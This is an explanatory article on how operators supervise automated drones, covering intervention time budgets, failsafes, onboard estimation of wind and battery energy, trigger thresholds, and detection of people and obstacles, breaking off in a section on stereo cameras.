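# Human oversight of automated drones: alerts, pre-programmed responses and handover to an operator

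## Who supervises an automated drone, and what intervening involves

An automated drone is an uncrewed aircraft that takes off, follows a route, does a job and lands under the control of an onboard computer, while a person on the ground, called the operator, supervises it and can step in. Companies use such drones to deliver parcels, inspect infrastructure, search for missing people and stage light shows. Many of these flights go beyond visual line of sight, so the operator cannot see the drone directly. Regulators often also use "operator" for the firm that runs the flights, but "company" is clearer.

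Amazon's delivery drones in North Randall, Ohio, are an ordinary example of automated drones that flight monitors watch but nobody steers. *Amazon's Prime Air drones are now delivering packages to homes*, from News 5 Cleveland, describes a fleet of 20 drones that leaves from a fenced area in a parking lot and serves addresses within eight miles. The customer chooses a drop point on an aerial image of the property. The drone flies there, releases a parcel of less than five pounds from about 12 feet without landing, and flies back.

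The autopilot, a small computer on the drone that runs the flight software, handles most of the work on such a flight. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the beginner's guide to an open-source autopilot, lists a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer as the minimum sensors that autopilot needs. Automatic flight also requires a source of global position, such as GPS. The autopilot uses these readings to work out the drone's position, tilt and speed, and adjusts the motors to keep the drone stable and on its route.

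The ground control station is the computer, displays and controls through which the operator monitors and commands the drone. Before take-off, the operator or the company uses it to load the route and set a geofence, a programmed boundary that the drone should not cross. During the flight, it shows the drone's position, speed and battery level. The command link, a radio or mobile-network connection, carries these data to the station and the operator's commands to the drone. The autopilot makes its fast corrections on board, so losing the link does not bring the drone down. However, nobody on the ground can intervene while the link is lost, and the drone can only follow its stored instructions.

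The operator spends most of an uneventful flight watching. An article in eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, argues that "operator" is a better word than "pilot" because the aircraft does the flying and the person on the ground acts more as a mission manager. One operator is still legally responsible for the flight, whether or not he or she ever touches a control stick. In the United States, that person is the remote pilot in command.

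Distance also limits what the operator can know. In *The unseen hand*, Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San José State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, tells Marchbank that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft is in turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. Unless someone at the scene calls in, the operator learns about trouble only through a sensor, a link and a display.

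### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the drone waits for a person's approval or input before it acts, and on the loop when the drone acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The drone goes ahead without an answer only in the second case, which matters most when the operator is slow. With a human in the loop, a needed action then comes late or never, while with a human on the loop, the drone has already acted, rightly or wrongly, by the time the operator answers.

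The same flight can have a human in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe DroneResponse, a system they were developing with emergency responders. In their main example, several drones search a river for a drowning person. When the vision software on a drone with few permissions finds a likely victim, a human is in the loop, because the drone sends the image to the operator and starts tracking only after a person has confirmed the sighting. If the same drone's battery runs low, a human is on the loop, because the system first raises an alert on the operator's screen and eventually starts a return to launch, the flight back to the take-off point, without waiting for a reply.

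The type of event does not determine which arrangement applies either. Scheff, Sadler and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*, a NASA memorandum on small drones, use a fictional wildfire survey in which each operator commands ten aircraft. When one drone's battery starts to drain unusually fast, the software proposes new routes, but the operator has to review and approve them before the drones fly them, which puts the human in the loop. Permissions can also change in mid-flight. If a DroneResponse drone is busy with a critical task, its operator can forbid it to return on low battery. Agrawal and colleagues report a case from their discussions with the US Navy in which a drone has found a sailor overboard, with no other help nearby. The drone would stay until its battery ran out, then land on the water and serve as a beacon.

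The labels therefore apply to single decisions, and saying that a drone as a whole "has a human on the loop" tells a reader little. Another eVTOL News article makes a similar point about trust. A drone may need supervision for a complex task but not for a simple transit in good conditions on the same trip.

Regulators have a finer scale. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, wrote it for the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of aviation authorities. It has six levels, and EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates them with the control of airspeed:

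- Level 0: the pilot works the throttle, with no measurement of airspeed.
- Level 1: the pilot still works the throttle, and a display shows the airspeed and its limits.
- Level 2: the pilot sets an airspeed and the machine works the throttle.
- Level 3: the machine sets the airspeed while a person supervises continuously.
- Level 4: the machine sets the airspeed and alerts a person if it breaches a limit.
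- Level 5: nobody has to monitor or intervene.

Judged by whether the drone waits for the operator, levels 3 and 4 both have a human on the loop. At level 3 the operator should already be watching when something goes wrong, while at level 4 the operator may be doing something else and relies on an alert, a visual, audible or tactile signal meant to draw attention to an event. EU Drone Port's example of level 4 is "drone-in-a-box" surveillance, in which the drone is kept in a docking station and flies its rounds from there. Scheff and colleagues placed the industry between levels 2 and 3 in early 2025.

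### The steps of an intervention

Trevor Wischnewsky is a remote pilot in command at Flytrex, a company that delivers food and other goods by drone around Dallas. Wischnewsky does not fly the drones. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in *MIT Technology Review*, the wind once picked up suddenly, seconds after a drone had taken off, and Wischnewsky stepped in and returned it safely. An intervention of that kind looks like a single act. It consists of eight steps, each of which takes time:

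1. A sensor detects the event, and software separates it from noise.
2. The system sends an alert, which travels down the command link to the ground control station.
3. The operator notices the alert.
4. The operator understands which drone it concerns, what is happening and where it will lead.
5. The operator decides what to do.
6. The operator enters a command.
7. The command travels up the link.
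8. The drone manoeuvres until it is out of danger.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish several ways for an operator to intervene, and the command in step 6 seldom involves moving a control stick. The operator can supply information the drone lacks, such as a better estimate of when the rescue boat will arrive, or give a direct order, such as "return" or "stop tracking". The operator can also widen or narrow what the drone may do without asking.

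Steps 3 to 6 together make up the response time, which runs from the start of the alert to the operator's first effective command. Against the whole chain stands the time budget: the time between the moment an event can be detected and the moment it is too late to prevent harm. Let D be the time for detection, A the time for the alert to reach the operator, R the response time, L the time the command spends on the link, M the time for the manoeuvre and B the time budget. An intervention can succeed only if

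D + A + R + L + M < B

or, solved for the human part,

R < B − (D + A + L + M).

The second form gives the longest response time an event allows. It also shows where a designer can gain time. A sensor that sees farther raises B, a faster link lowers A and L, and a more agile drone lowers M. A clearer display lowers R, though by how much has to be measured.

Where the inequality does not hold, the operator cannot prevent the harm, however skilled or attentive. Only a failsafe can help. This is a pre-programmed response, such as landing, holding position or returning to launch, that the drone starts by itself when a set condition is met. It removes A, R and L from the sum, so the condition becomes D + M < B. A failsafe is also the only possible response to any event while the link is lost, because no command can reach the drone. If D + M exceeds B, no reaction is fast enough, and safety depends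 on choices made before take-off. Amazon's drones in Ohio, for instance, fly only in daylight and when the weather permits.

A failsafe can also give the operator more time to respond. Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia, which makes the Aerosonde drone, told Marchbank that if the engine fails, the aircraft immediately cuts its electrical load and heads for base. Devries said the operator who sees the error message knows that the first emergency steps are under way and can think about the rest.

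### Four events and their time budgets

Strong wind, people near the drone, a possible collision and a low battery account for much of what an operator has to watch for. The table gives only illustrative orders of magnitude, and actual figures depend on the drone, its speed, its height and its surroundings.

| Event | Illustrative time budget | What uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | Seconds for a gust near the ground; minutes for a steady headwind | The drone drifts into an obstacle, or burns the charge it needs to get back |
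| Person below | A few seconds | The person walks under a drone that is landing or about to release a parcel |
| Collision with another aircraft | Roughly 10 to 15 seconds, head-on, with onboard cameras | The two flight paths meet |
| Low battery | Minutes; less after a sudden fault | The remaining charge falls below what the flight to a landing place needs |

There is little time to intervene to protect a person on the ground. Someone walking at a normal pace covers five metres in under four seconds, and a parcel released from 12 feet lands in a little under one second. Any intervention has to come before the parcel is released, because no command can stop its fall.

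*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) calculates how much time a camera-based detect-and-avoid system has to prevent a collision. Such a system finds other aircraft and either guides the avoidance manoeuvre or flies it. The cameras reliably detect a six-rotor drone at up to 287 metres, which leaves at most about 14 seconds before a head-on collision. They detect a larger winged drone at 525 metres, but this leaves only about 13 seconds because the two aircraft approach each other faster. The distances and times imply closing speeds of about 20 metres per second for the six-rotor drone and 40 for the winged one.

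If the time in the inequality is 14 seconds, and the alert takes one second to reach the screen, the command one second to return and the manoeuvre five seconds, the operator has seven seconds to notice, understand, decide and command. The operator has less time if the two aircraft are to pass at a comfortable distance. Software also has little time to respond. The delivery drone in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) commits to one pre-programmed manoeuvre, in which it steers to the edge of the space it may use, flies parallel to its route for a fixed time and then rejoins it. Revising the manoeuvre halfway through would bring little benefit, because little time remains before the two aircraft are closest.

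A low-battery alert allows more time by comparison, but the manoeuvre is the whole flight home, so M takes up most of B. Suppose the alert comes with six minutes of flight left and the drone is four minutes from base, which leaves two minutes for everything else. In the wildfire scenario, Scheff and colleagues assume three minutes from the battery alert to the operator's approval of the new routes. A drone that waited for that approval would run out of charge a minute short of home, while one that turned back by itself at the alert would arrive with nearly two minutes to spare. The events also interact, because hovering in a safe place while another aircraft passes gives the operator more time to deal with the aircraft but drains the battery.

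### From one drone to many

In early civil drone flying, each drone had its own pilot, who kept it in sight and steered it or stood ready to. Autopilots now do the steady work and leave people only the exceptions, which are rare on any one drone, so one person can supervise several. Wischnewsky watches up to ten drones at the busiest times, and Scheff and colleagues give a ratio of one operator to 16 drones for Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Some duties no longer grow with the fleet. For example, a small team can set weather limits once, and software then applies them to every aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) likewise assumes that many of the new drones don't need constant interaction with a pilot. Under the FAA's proposed rule, known as Part 108, responsibility for safety would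 shift from individuals towards companies and their systems. An operations supervisor would answer for the whole operation, with flight coordinators closer to the aircraft where the design requires them. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

When one operator supervises many drones, the time budget must also include the time an alert waits while the operator deals with another aircraft. Wind and passing traffic affect neighbouring drones together, so even rare exceptions overlap more often than they would if they were independent. In a second episode of the wildfire scenario, a light aircraft crosses the survey area unannounced, and one operator has to move three drones out of its way while a colleague moves four. If the operator handles them one by one, the response time for the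 last drone includes the time spent on the others, and the inequality has to hold for that drone too.

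## How strong wind and low battery are detected

A drone can detect strong wind and a low battery indirectly, using the sensors it already carries for flying. The autopilot estimates the wind from what the drone has to do to stay in place, and the remaining energy from the voltage and current at the battery's terminals. Both estimates have errors, which matter most on the way home because the wind determines how much energy the return flight takes.

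### Wind from tilt, motor effort and drift

Few small drones carry an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind directly. *Design and Implementation of a High-Precision Wind-Estimation UAV with Onboard Sensors* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial ultrasonic anemometer on DJI's Matrice 300, a large four-rotor drone, adds 780 g, draws 12 W and needs a mast of about 37 cm to stand clear of the rotors' wash. Most drones instead detect wind by its effect on their own flight. Wind pushes a hovering drone sideways, GPS registers the drift, and the autopilot tilts the drone into the wind until the drift stops, more steeply in stronger wind.

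In a steady hover the forces balance. Let T be the thrust of the rotors, θ the tilt from level, m the drone's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The vertical part of the thrust carries the weight:

T cos θ = mg

The horizontal part cancels the drag:

T sin θ = ½ρC<sub>d</sub>Av²

Here ρ is the density of the air, A the area the drone presents to the wind, C<sub>d</sub> the drag coefficient (a number for how strongly the drone's shape resists the air) and v the wind speed. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the thrust:

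tan θ = ρC<sub>d</sub>Av² / 2mg

so that

v = √(2mg tan θ / ρC<sub>d</sub>A)

For a drone with an assumed mass of 2 kg and C<sub>d</sub>A of 0.04 m², in air of 1.2 kg/m³, a tilt of 5° means a wind of about 8.5 m/s, and a tilt of 10° about 12 m/s. Near 10°, an error of one degree in the tilt shifts the wind estimate by only 0.6 m/s. Near 1°, the same error can raise the estimate from 3.8 m/s to 5.3 m/s. The method is therefore poor in a breeze but more accurate in the strong winds that matter for safety.

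The autopilot can infer little about a horizontal wind from motor effort alone, because at a tilt of 10° the rotors have to produce only 1.5% more thrust than in still air. But it can use the motor speeds to estimate the rotors' thrust, then attribute any remaining force to the air.

The hover formula fails in several ordinary situations. A gust can pass before the drone settles at a new tilt, and until it settles, the formula still gives the old wind speed. A heavier drone tilts less in the same wind, so if the drone above picks up a 500 g parcel and its software still assumes 2 kg, the formula gives 10.7 m/s for a wind of 12 m/s. In forward flight, the tilt depends on the drone's speed through the air, so the autopilot has to separate the wind from the drone's motion over the ground, which it knows from GPS. Acceleration is a bigger problem, because the drone also has to tilt to speed up.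 If the same drone accelerates from rest at 1 m/s per second in still air, it tilts as much as it would hovering in a wind of 9 m/s.

### How accurate current estimators are

Recent estimators no longer assume a steady hover. Udagedara and Bisheban (2026), in *Realtime Wind Estimation using Low Cost Quadrotor Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, calculate the acceleration the drone would have without wind, given its thrust and rotation, and subtract it from the accelerometer reading. The difference multiplied by the drone's mass is roughly the drag, which gives the wind relative to the drone. A filter refines the result with GPS and gyroscope readings. In simulations of a 2 kg drone, the typical error was 0.45 to 0.85 m/s along each horizontal axis and 1.05 to 1.35 m/s vertically. Errors may well be larger on a real drone, because the simulation assumed GPS noise of 0.1 m from a receiver rated at about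 2 m, on the grounds that the flights were short.

*Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) similarly combines inertial sensor readings with an aerodynamic model to estimate wind on drones too small to carry a wind sensor.

Yu and colleagues tested their wind estimator on a real aircraft. The estimator calculates the outside force on the drone from thrust, attitude and acceleration, then converts this force to wind using a map that the team measured in a wind tunnel. The map has to cover every direction, because the same wind pushed the drone harder from some sides than from others. In the tunnel, the error was 0.32 m/s in still air and 0.06 m/s in a 10 m/s wind. Outdoors, it was 0.22 m/s in a hover and 0.29 m/s when the drone flew circles. These figures may not hold for an ordinary drone, because the team had hung a grooved barrel under the aircraft to increase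 its drag and make the wind easier to sense. The outdoor comparison also could not include short gusts, because the reference anemometer stood six metres away and gave one reading about every three seconds.

The estimator is also slow to register gusts. It follows changes in the wind only up to about half a cycle per second, and its raw output is noisy enough to need smoothing, which adds delay. At 10 m/s, a conventional filter lagged 3.4 seconds behind the one Yu and colleagues designed. Near the ground, there may be only a few seconds to respond to a gust, so a detection delay of that size can leave the operator no time to act once the alert appears.

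Strong wind is harder to estimate in turbulence than in the smooth flow of a wind tunnel. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) tested a learned estimator in simulated turbulence. Its error grew from 0.58 m/s in winds below 4 m/s to 1.24 m/s in winds above 16 m/s, but shrank as a share of wind speed. Its direction error fell from 5.3° to 2.1°.

### Forecasts, ground anemometers and wind at flight height

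Before take-off, a company can learn about the wind from a forecast or from an anemometer at the launch site. A forecast covers the whole route and the hours ahead, but it averages over an area much larger than a street or a hillside. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warns in *You Have Control* (2023) that local terrain and objects on the ground can make forecast wind speeds inaccurate. An anemometer measures the actual wind, but only at one point close to the ground.

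Wind usually strengthens with height. A common rule of thumb for open country is that wind speed increases with the one-seventh power of height, so 6 m/s on a 10 m mast implies about 8.3 m/s at 100 m. Two drones at different heights can therefore face quite different winds even when the ground reading is the same. Crews at Docklands in Melbourne and at Poole in England had accidents in winds too strong for their drones.

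The rule of thumb fails near buildings. Air speeds up around corners and through gaps, slows behind walls and forms eddies, so a drone can pass from shelter into a strong crosswind within a few metres. ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, modelled such winds for *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025). It found that extreme wind shear (a sharp change in wind over a short distance), turbulence and rotating air significantly degrade a drone's performance and manoeuvrability at low altitude in cities.

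These local differences also affect how much energy a route takes. The planner in *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) calculates that energy from a three-dimensional estimate of the local wind, while the baseline planner assumes still air. The study compares how much energy the two planners' routes use in a detailed airflow simulation. Its energy model leaves out gusts and short-term turbulence, so a route planned this way still needs an energy margin for them.

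An onboard wind estimate is made at the right height, but it is available only after take-off and only for the drone's current position. The CAA suggests that operators who are in doubt use the estimate by flying the drone to the planned height upwind of the take-off point and judging the conditions there before letting it go downwind. If the wind is too strong for the drone, it then drifts towards home. The advice follows reported losses of control in which drones could not fly back against the wind even in "sport mode", their fastest setting.

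### Remaining energy from voltage, current and temperature

A drone must estimate its remaining battery charge from indirect evidence, whereas a sensor can measure the fuel in a tank. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* describes three ways to estimate the charge, each building on the one before.

The simplest compares the measured voltage with the voltages of a full and an empty battery. For lithium-polymer batteries, the guide puts a full cell at 4.05 V and the practical minimum in flight at 3.5 V. The difficulty is that current flowing through the battery's own internal resistance lowers the voltage at its terminals:

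V = V<sub>0</sub> − IR

where V<sub>0</sub> is the voltage without load, I the current and R the resistance. At a typical 5 milliohms per cell, a current of 20 A takes 0.1 V off each cell. On a scale that runs evenly from 4.05 to 3.5 V, this looks like the loss of 18% of the charge, and it disappears when the motors slow down. A drone climbing hard or fighting a gust thus seems emptier than it is.

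The second method estimates R during the flight and adds the lost voltage back. The third also counts the charge that has left the battery, by multiplying current by time. The count needs a starting value from the voltage, and it can't show whether a battery holds less than its rated capacity. PX4 therefore combines the count with the voltage estimate and gives the voltage more weight as the battery empties.

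Even the better methods can fail if they are set up poorly. *Battery State Estimation Not Working*, a post on the PX4 user forum, describes a user who had tried both and still saw the estimate fall from over 90% to under 10% within seconds of full throttle. The voltage had dropped only from 12.0 to 11.6 V. For a three-cell battery, that is a fall from about 91% to 67% on the even scale above, so the crude method would have done better. This is one user's report, but it shows how inaccurate the estimate behind a false low-battery alert can be.

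Age causes the opposite error. Suppose a battery sold as 5,000 milliampere-hours has faded to 4,000. After the drone has drawn 3,500, a gauge that only counts the charge drawn shows 30% left, but the true figure is 12.5%. Resistance also rises as cells degrade. According to Texas Instruments' *Approaches to Deal with Battery Dynamics* (2025), one common type of battery gauge relies on resistance measured on a new battery, or updates it only when the load has been steady for long enough. The load on a drone's battery is seldom steady in gusty wind.

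Load also changes how much of the charge the drone can use. At a high current the terminal voltage reaches its minimum sooner, as Texas Instruments notes, and the battery is then effectively empty although some charge remains. Towards the end of a flight, the falling voltage makes the drone draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Power is voltage times current, so a drone that needs 400 W draws 25 A at 16 V but almost 29 A at 14 V. The last fifth of the charge therefore lasts a shorter time than the first.

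Cold raises the resistance further, which matters most when the current is high, as it always is for a drone in flight. *Predicting smartphone battery time-to-empty(TTE) on an open-source PinePhone platform* shows a similar pattern in a simulated phone battery. Under heavy use, the phone ran for 0.85 hours at −10 °C and 1.35 hours at 45 °C. In deep sleep the relative difference was much smaller, with 24.5 hours in the cold and 27.8 in the heat.

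The best flight evidence comes from NASA. In *Performance of Two Battery Prognostic Applications used by Two Octocopters*, Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran two battery models on board two eight-rotor drones weighing 9 to 13 kg. They compared the energy each model estimated at landing with a reference value derived from the battery's resting voltage after the flight. They put overall accuracy at ±10 to ±15%, but in a set of 16 flights that included deep discharges, each model was off by more than 30 percentage points at least once.

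Much of this is because the voltage declines slowly until the battery has used about 90% of its charge and then drops steeply, so the models were least accurate during that drop, when an error is most dangerous. Temperature also affected their accuracy, even in mild weather. Below about 21 °C they tended to predict a higher voltage than the battery delivered, and Hogge and colleagues had to adjust them by hand for warm and cool days.

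### The energy needed to get home

Whether a battery charge is low depends on the flight that remains. A drone 2 km from home that flies at 12 m/s through the air needs 167 seconds to return in still air. Against a headwind of 8 m/s, it moves over the ground at only 4 m/s and needs 500 seconds. On the way out, the same wind would have pushed it along at 20 m/s and the trip would have taken 100 seconds, so the outward flight would have seemed normal.

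The general expression for the ground speed v<sub>g</sub> towards home is

v<sub>g</sub> = √(v<sub>a</sub>² − w<sub>c</sub>²) − w<sub>h</sub>

where v<sub>a</sub> is the airspeed, w<sub>h</sub> the part of the wind blowing against the drone and w<sub>c</sub> the part blowing across its path. A pure crosswind of 8 m/s stretches the trip to 224 seconds. If v<sub>g</sub> is zero or less, the drone cannot get home at that airspeed on any amount of charge.

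Energy is power multiplied by time, corrected for losses between battery and propellers, as *Energy-Efficient Drone Logistics for Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) sets out for take-off, cruise, hover and landing. For a return over distance d this gives

E<sub>home</sub> = (P<sub>climb</sub>t<sub>climb</sub> + P<sub>cruise</sub>d/v<sub>g</sub> + P<sub>land</sub>t<sub>land</sub>)/η + E<sub>reserve</sub>

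Each P is the power the propellers need in one phase, and each t is how long that phase lasts. η is the efficiency, and E<sub>reserve</sub> covers errors and delays. The drone has to turn back before its usable energy falls to E<sub>home</sub>.

For many multirotor drones, the calculation reduces to comparing times. *A Modular Energy Aware Framework for Multicopter Modeling* (2025) found that level flight at top speed takes only slightly more power than hovering. A drone might have a battery that lasts 1,500 seconds at constant power, need one minute to land and keep a 10% reserve. In still air, it must start back from 2 km away with 25% of its charge: 11% for the flight, 4% for the landing and 10% for the reserve. Against the 8 m/s headwind, it needs 47%. If the company had fixed the threshold at 25%, the drone would start back with 375 seconds of power for a 500-second flight and run out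 in the air 500 m from home.

The effect of small errors in the wind estimate grows in the same way. If the headwind is 9 m/s instead of the estimated 8, the trip takes 667 seconds, a third longer than predicted. In calm conditions, an unnoticed headwind of 1 m/s adds only 15 seconds. An estimator with an error of 1 m/s is therefore accurate enough in calm conditions but not when the wind approaches the drone's own speed.

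The most efficient airspeed in still air is too slow for a strong headwind, so flying faster helps. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, the same drone would cover the 2 km against the 8 m/s wind in 286 seconds and, if the power hardly changed, save more than 40% of the energy.

The reserve has to cover the remaining errors. *Model-Predictive Planning and Airspeed Regulation to Minimize Flight Energy Consumption* (2025) cites field tests in which a model underestimated the energy of forward flight, with an error of 16.5%. *A Bayesian Learning Approach for Drone Coverage Network* (2026), on drones for cardiac arrests in Scotland, found that the battery use of vertical take-off and landing was also hard to predict, and was higher in stronger wind and from a greater cruise height. If the flight and landing in the headwind example take 16.5% more energy than calculated and the battery reading is ten points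 too high, the two errors add up to about 16% of the battery, which is more than the assumed reserve.

### Trigger thresholds

Current systems mostly detect strong wind by comparing its speed with a fixed limit. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes two limits, a lower one that triggers a repeated warning and a higher one that can start a failsafe. The default action at the higher limit is "none", so a company has to choose one. *High Wind Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad, sets the limit at 14 m/s. *Failsafes*, FlytBase's guide to its program for managing drones remotely, lets the user choose both the speed and the action.

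A limit of this kind suits only the aircraft it was made for. The drone in the headwind example would be unable to return once the wind reached 12 m/s, so a 14 m/s limit would take effect too late. Many DJI and Autel drones show a high-wind message advising the operator to fly with caution and keep the aircraft in sight. AirData's *High Wind Velocity*, an entry in an online list of drone messages, rates this message "low risk", but adds that a sustained headwind can greatly reduce battery life. The rating would mislead an operator whose drone is far downwind with half its charge gone.

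Battery thresholds come in three forms, and only the last takes account of how far the drone has to fly.

| Form | Example | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ArduPilot, basic setup | Voltage below 10.5 V for more than 10 seconds, or remaining capacity below a set amount |
| Staged | PX4, and ArduPilot with its second layer | Successively lower levels, typically for return and then landing; PX4 adds an earlier warning |
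| Computed | PX4, distance-aware return | Estimated flight time left falls to the time needed to get home, plus a margin |

ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the guide for another open-source autopilot, suggests 20% of full capacity for the fixed amount. The ten-second wait keeps a brief sag in voltage from setting off the failsafe but delays detection by ten seconds. Users can change the wait or switch to a voltage corrected for sag. The default of 10.5 V needs to be checked against the number of cells in the battery. It equals 3.5 V per cell for a three-cell battery, but only 1.75 V per cell for a six-cell one, which would be ruined long before its voltage fell that low.

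Staged levels set one charge at which the drone should return and a lower one at which it should land immediately. They still don't account for distance or wind, so a company that sets them high enough for the worst return loses flying time on every other trip. By default, PX4 also prevents the drone from starting its motors when the charge is below the middle level.

The computed return point comes closest to the formula above. PX4 estimates how long the planned flight back will take, including climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin. It compares this with the flight time left in the battery, which for ordinary batteries it calculates from charge, capacity and average current. A distant drone therefore turns back earlier than a near one. In PX4 version 1.17, this failsafe had its own setting, which let the user choose between ignoring the condition, warning and returning. The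 newer design includes it in the recommended battery setting, alongside the staged levels. A user who selects the warning-only option gets a message advising a return.

PX4 cannot estimate the flight time left on an ordinary battery unless someone has entered its capacity, which is unset by default. Without that estimate, the distance-aware return never triggers or warns, so its absence can go unnoticed. Only the staged battery levels then protect the drone, and they are the same whether it is 200 m or 2 km from home.

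## How people, obstacles and other aircraft are detected

A drone can infer the wind from its tilt and its remaining charge from its voltage, but to detect a child on the lawn, a cable or a helicopter, it needs a camera or another outward-looking sensor, a map, or a signal broadcast by another aircraft. The time available to respond is the distance at which the drone detects something divided by the speed at which the two approach each other.

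### People in colour and thermal images

A colour camera records reflected light, and a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. The software usually passes each image to a neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures to recognise people from the air. The network draws a box around each likely person and gives it a score, and the system reports a person if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

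Height matters most, because it determines how many pixels a person fills. For a camera that points straight down from height H, with a field of view φ and N pixels across the image, each pixel covers a width on the ground of

w = 2H tan(φ/2) / N

The table applies this to a person half a metre across the shoulders and two assumed but typical cameras.

| Height | Colour camera, 4,000 pixels across, 70° view | Thermal camera, 640 pixels across, 45° view |
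|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 48 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 60 m | 24 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 120 m | 12 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 120 m, a person appears in the thermal image as a blur three pixels wide, which could equally be a dog or a warm stone. In the colour image the person is twelve pixels wide, but software often shrinks this image before analysis to save computing time. Reducing the image's width from 4,000 to 1,280 pixels leaves the person less than four pixels wide. The software can instead divide the full image into pieces and analyse each one. An image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels needs twelve pieces, which raises the detection time D to 0.6 seconds, assuming 50 milliseconds per piece.

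In bright sun, a colour camera set for the sunlit ground records a building's shadow as nearly black, so a person in dark clothes can't be seen in it. A thermal camera works in shade and at night, but it needs a difference in temperature between a person and the background. On a summer afternoon, the ground can be as warm as skin and clothing, which makes the person hard to distinguish. People usually look brighter than their surroundings in a thermal image, but on hot asphalt they look darker.

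Neither camera can see through a roof, a parasol or dense leaves. Partial cover is harder to judge, because the network may have to recognise a person from one arm and a shoulder. A view from directly overhead shows little more than the head and shoulders of someone standing, even in the open. A slanted view shows more of the body, but from farther away and with more trees and walls in between.

Several views help if the gaps between the leaves fall in different places. If leaves hide 70% of the ground in each image, and the gaps in five images are independent, only 17% of the ground would stay hidden in all five. Successive video frames from a hovering drone help much less, because the same branch hides the same person in each frame.

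Researchers usually report accuracy as recall, the share of the people present that the software finds, and precision, the share of its detections that really are people. If 100 people are in the images and the software reports 120 detections, 90 of them correct, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. When a drone is landing, the ten missed people matter more than the 30 false detections. In a search, the false detections also matter because each one takes the operator's time.

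These shares depend on how strictly a test matches the boxes. Many tests count a detection only if the area shared by the software's box and the true one is at least half the total area they cover. If the software puts a 48-pixel square box three pixels too far right and three too low, the overlap is 78%, which counts. With a 12-pixel box, the same error leaves an overlap of 39%, and the test records both a miss and a false alarm, even though an operator looking at the screen would have found the person. A low score on images from high altitude can therefore understate how useful the software is for raising an alert. High scores from low flights over open ground in daylight are also a poor guide to how well the software works in a shaded garden.

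### A clear landing spot and a populated route

Before a drone lands or releases a parcel, it has to check whether anyone is below. Flying lower makes people larger in the image but narrows the view. At 30 m, the colour camera in the table covers a strip 42 m wide, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s takes 15 seconds to get from its edge to the centre. At 12 feet, the height from which Amazon's drones in Ohio release their parcels, the strip is about 5 m wide and the same walk takes less than two seconds. A check from higher up gives earlier warning of people approaching, and a second check just before release can detect anyone the first one missed. A low detection threshold suits both checks, because a false alarm uses some battery charge and causes a delay, but a missed person could be injured.

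Planning a route requires an estimate of how many people a failing drone would be likely to hit. Cameras cannot provide this before take-off, so companies and regulators use population data. The expected number of people struck is roughly the population density multiplied by the area the falling drone would sweep. Over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, a drone that sweeps 10 m² would strike 0.03 people on average, if everyone were outdoors and evenly spread. On a crowded beach with one person per 20 m², the figure is 0.5, even if hardly anybody lives there.

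The proposed US rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, Part 108, sorts the ground below a drone into five categories by population density. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes Category 1 as remote or unpopulated and Category 5 as the downtown of a major city. Matt Sloane, co-founder of the drone company SkyfireAI, compares Category 3 to suburbs and housing estates in *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (2025). With a permit, the lighter of two proposed authorisations, companies could deliver parcels and survey land over areas up to Category 3. Demonstrations would be allowed up to Category 2, and agricultural flights, training and flight tests only over Category 1. Deliveries over Categories 4 and 5 would need an operating certificate, which brings closer oversight.

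The categories are based on LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The map divides the country into cells roughly 90 m across and estimates how many people are in each one by day and by night, with separate models for residents, workers, students, shoppers and prisoners. Category 5, the strictest, would cover everything within half a mile of a cell with at least 2,500 people. One very large office building could therefore place about two square kilometres around it in Category 5.

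A map of this kind includes the people who are usually in a place but not those who have come for a concert. The CAA warns that population data can mislead for city centres, event venues, beaches and commuter areas. Its own method uses the highest density within each grid square so that averaging does not hide a small crowded district, but a festival in a normally empty field is still missing from the data. The proposed US rule would allow flights over people but, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, not over large outdoor crowds, such as those at a concert, at a match or in a packed park. To comply, a company would have to learn about such crowds from a calendar, a local contact or a camera.

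### Wires, cranes and new buildings

Obstacles are stationary, and many of them are on maps. Before the flight, a company can load the height of the terrain and of known buildings and plan a route that clears them by a safe margin. The drone then spends no time detecting these obstacles, but the map must be complete and the drone must be able to determine its position. To detect obstacles that are not on the map, the drone needs a sensor, usually a pair of cameras, a lidar or a radar.

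Two cameras side by side measure distance much as two eyes do. A near object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If b is the spacing of the cameras, f their focal length in pixels and d the shift between the images, the distance is

Z = fb/d

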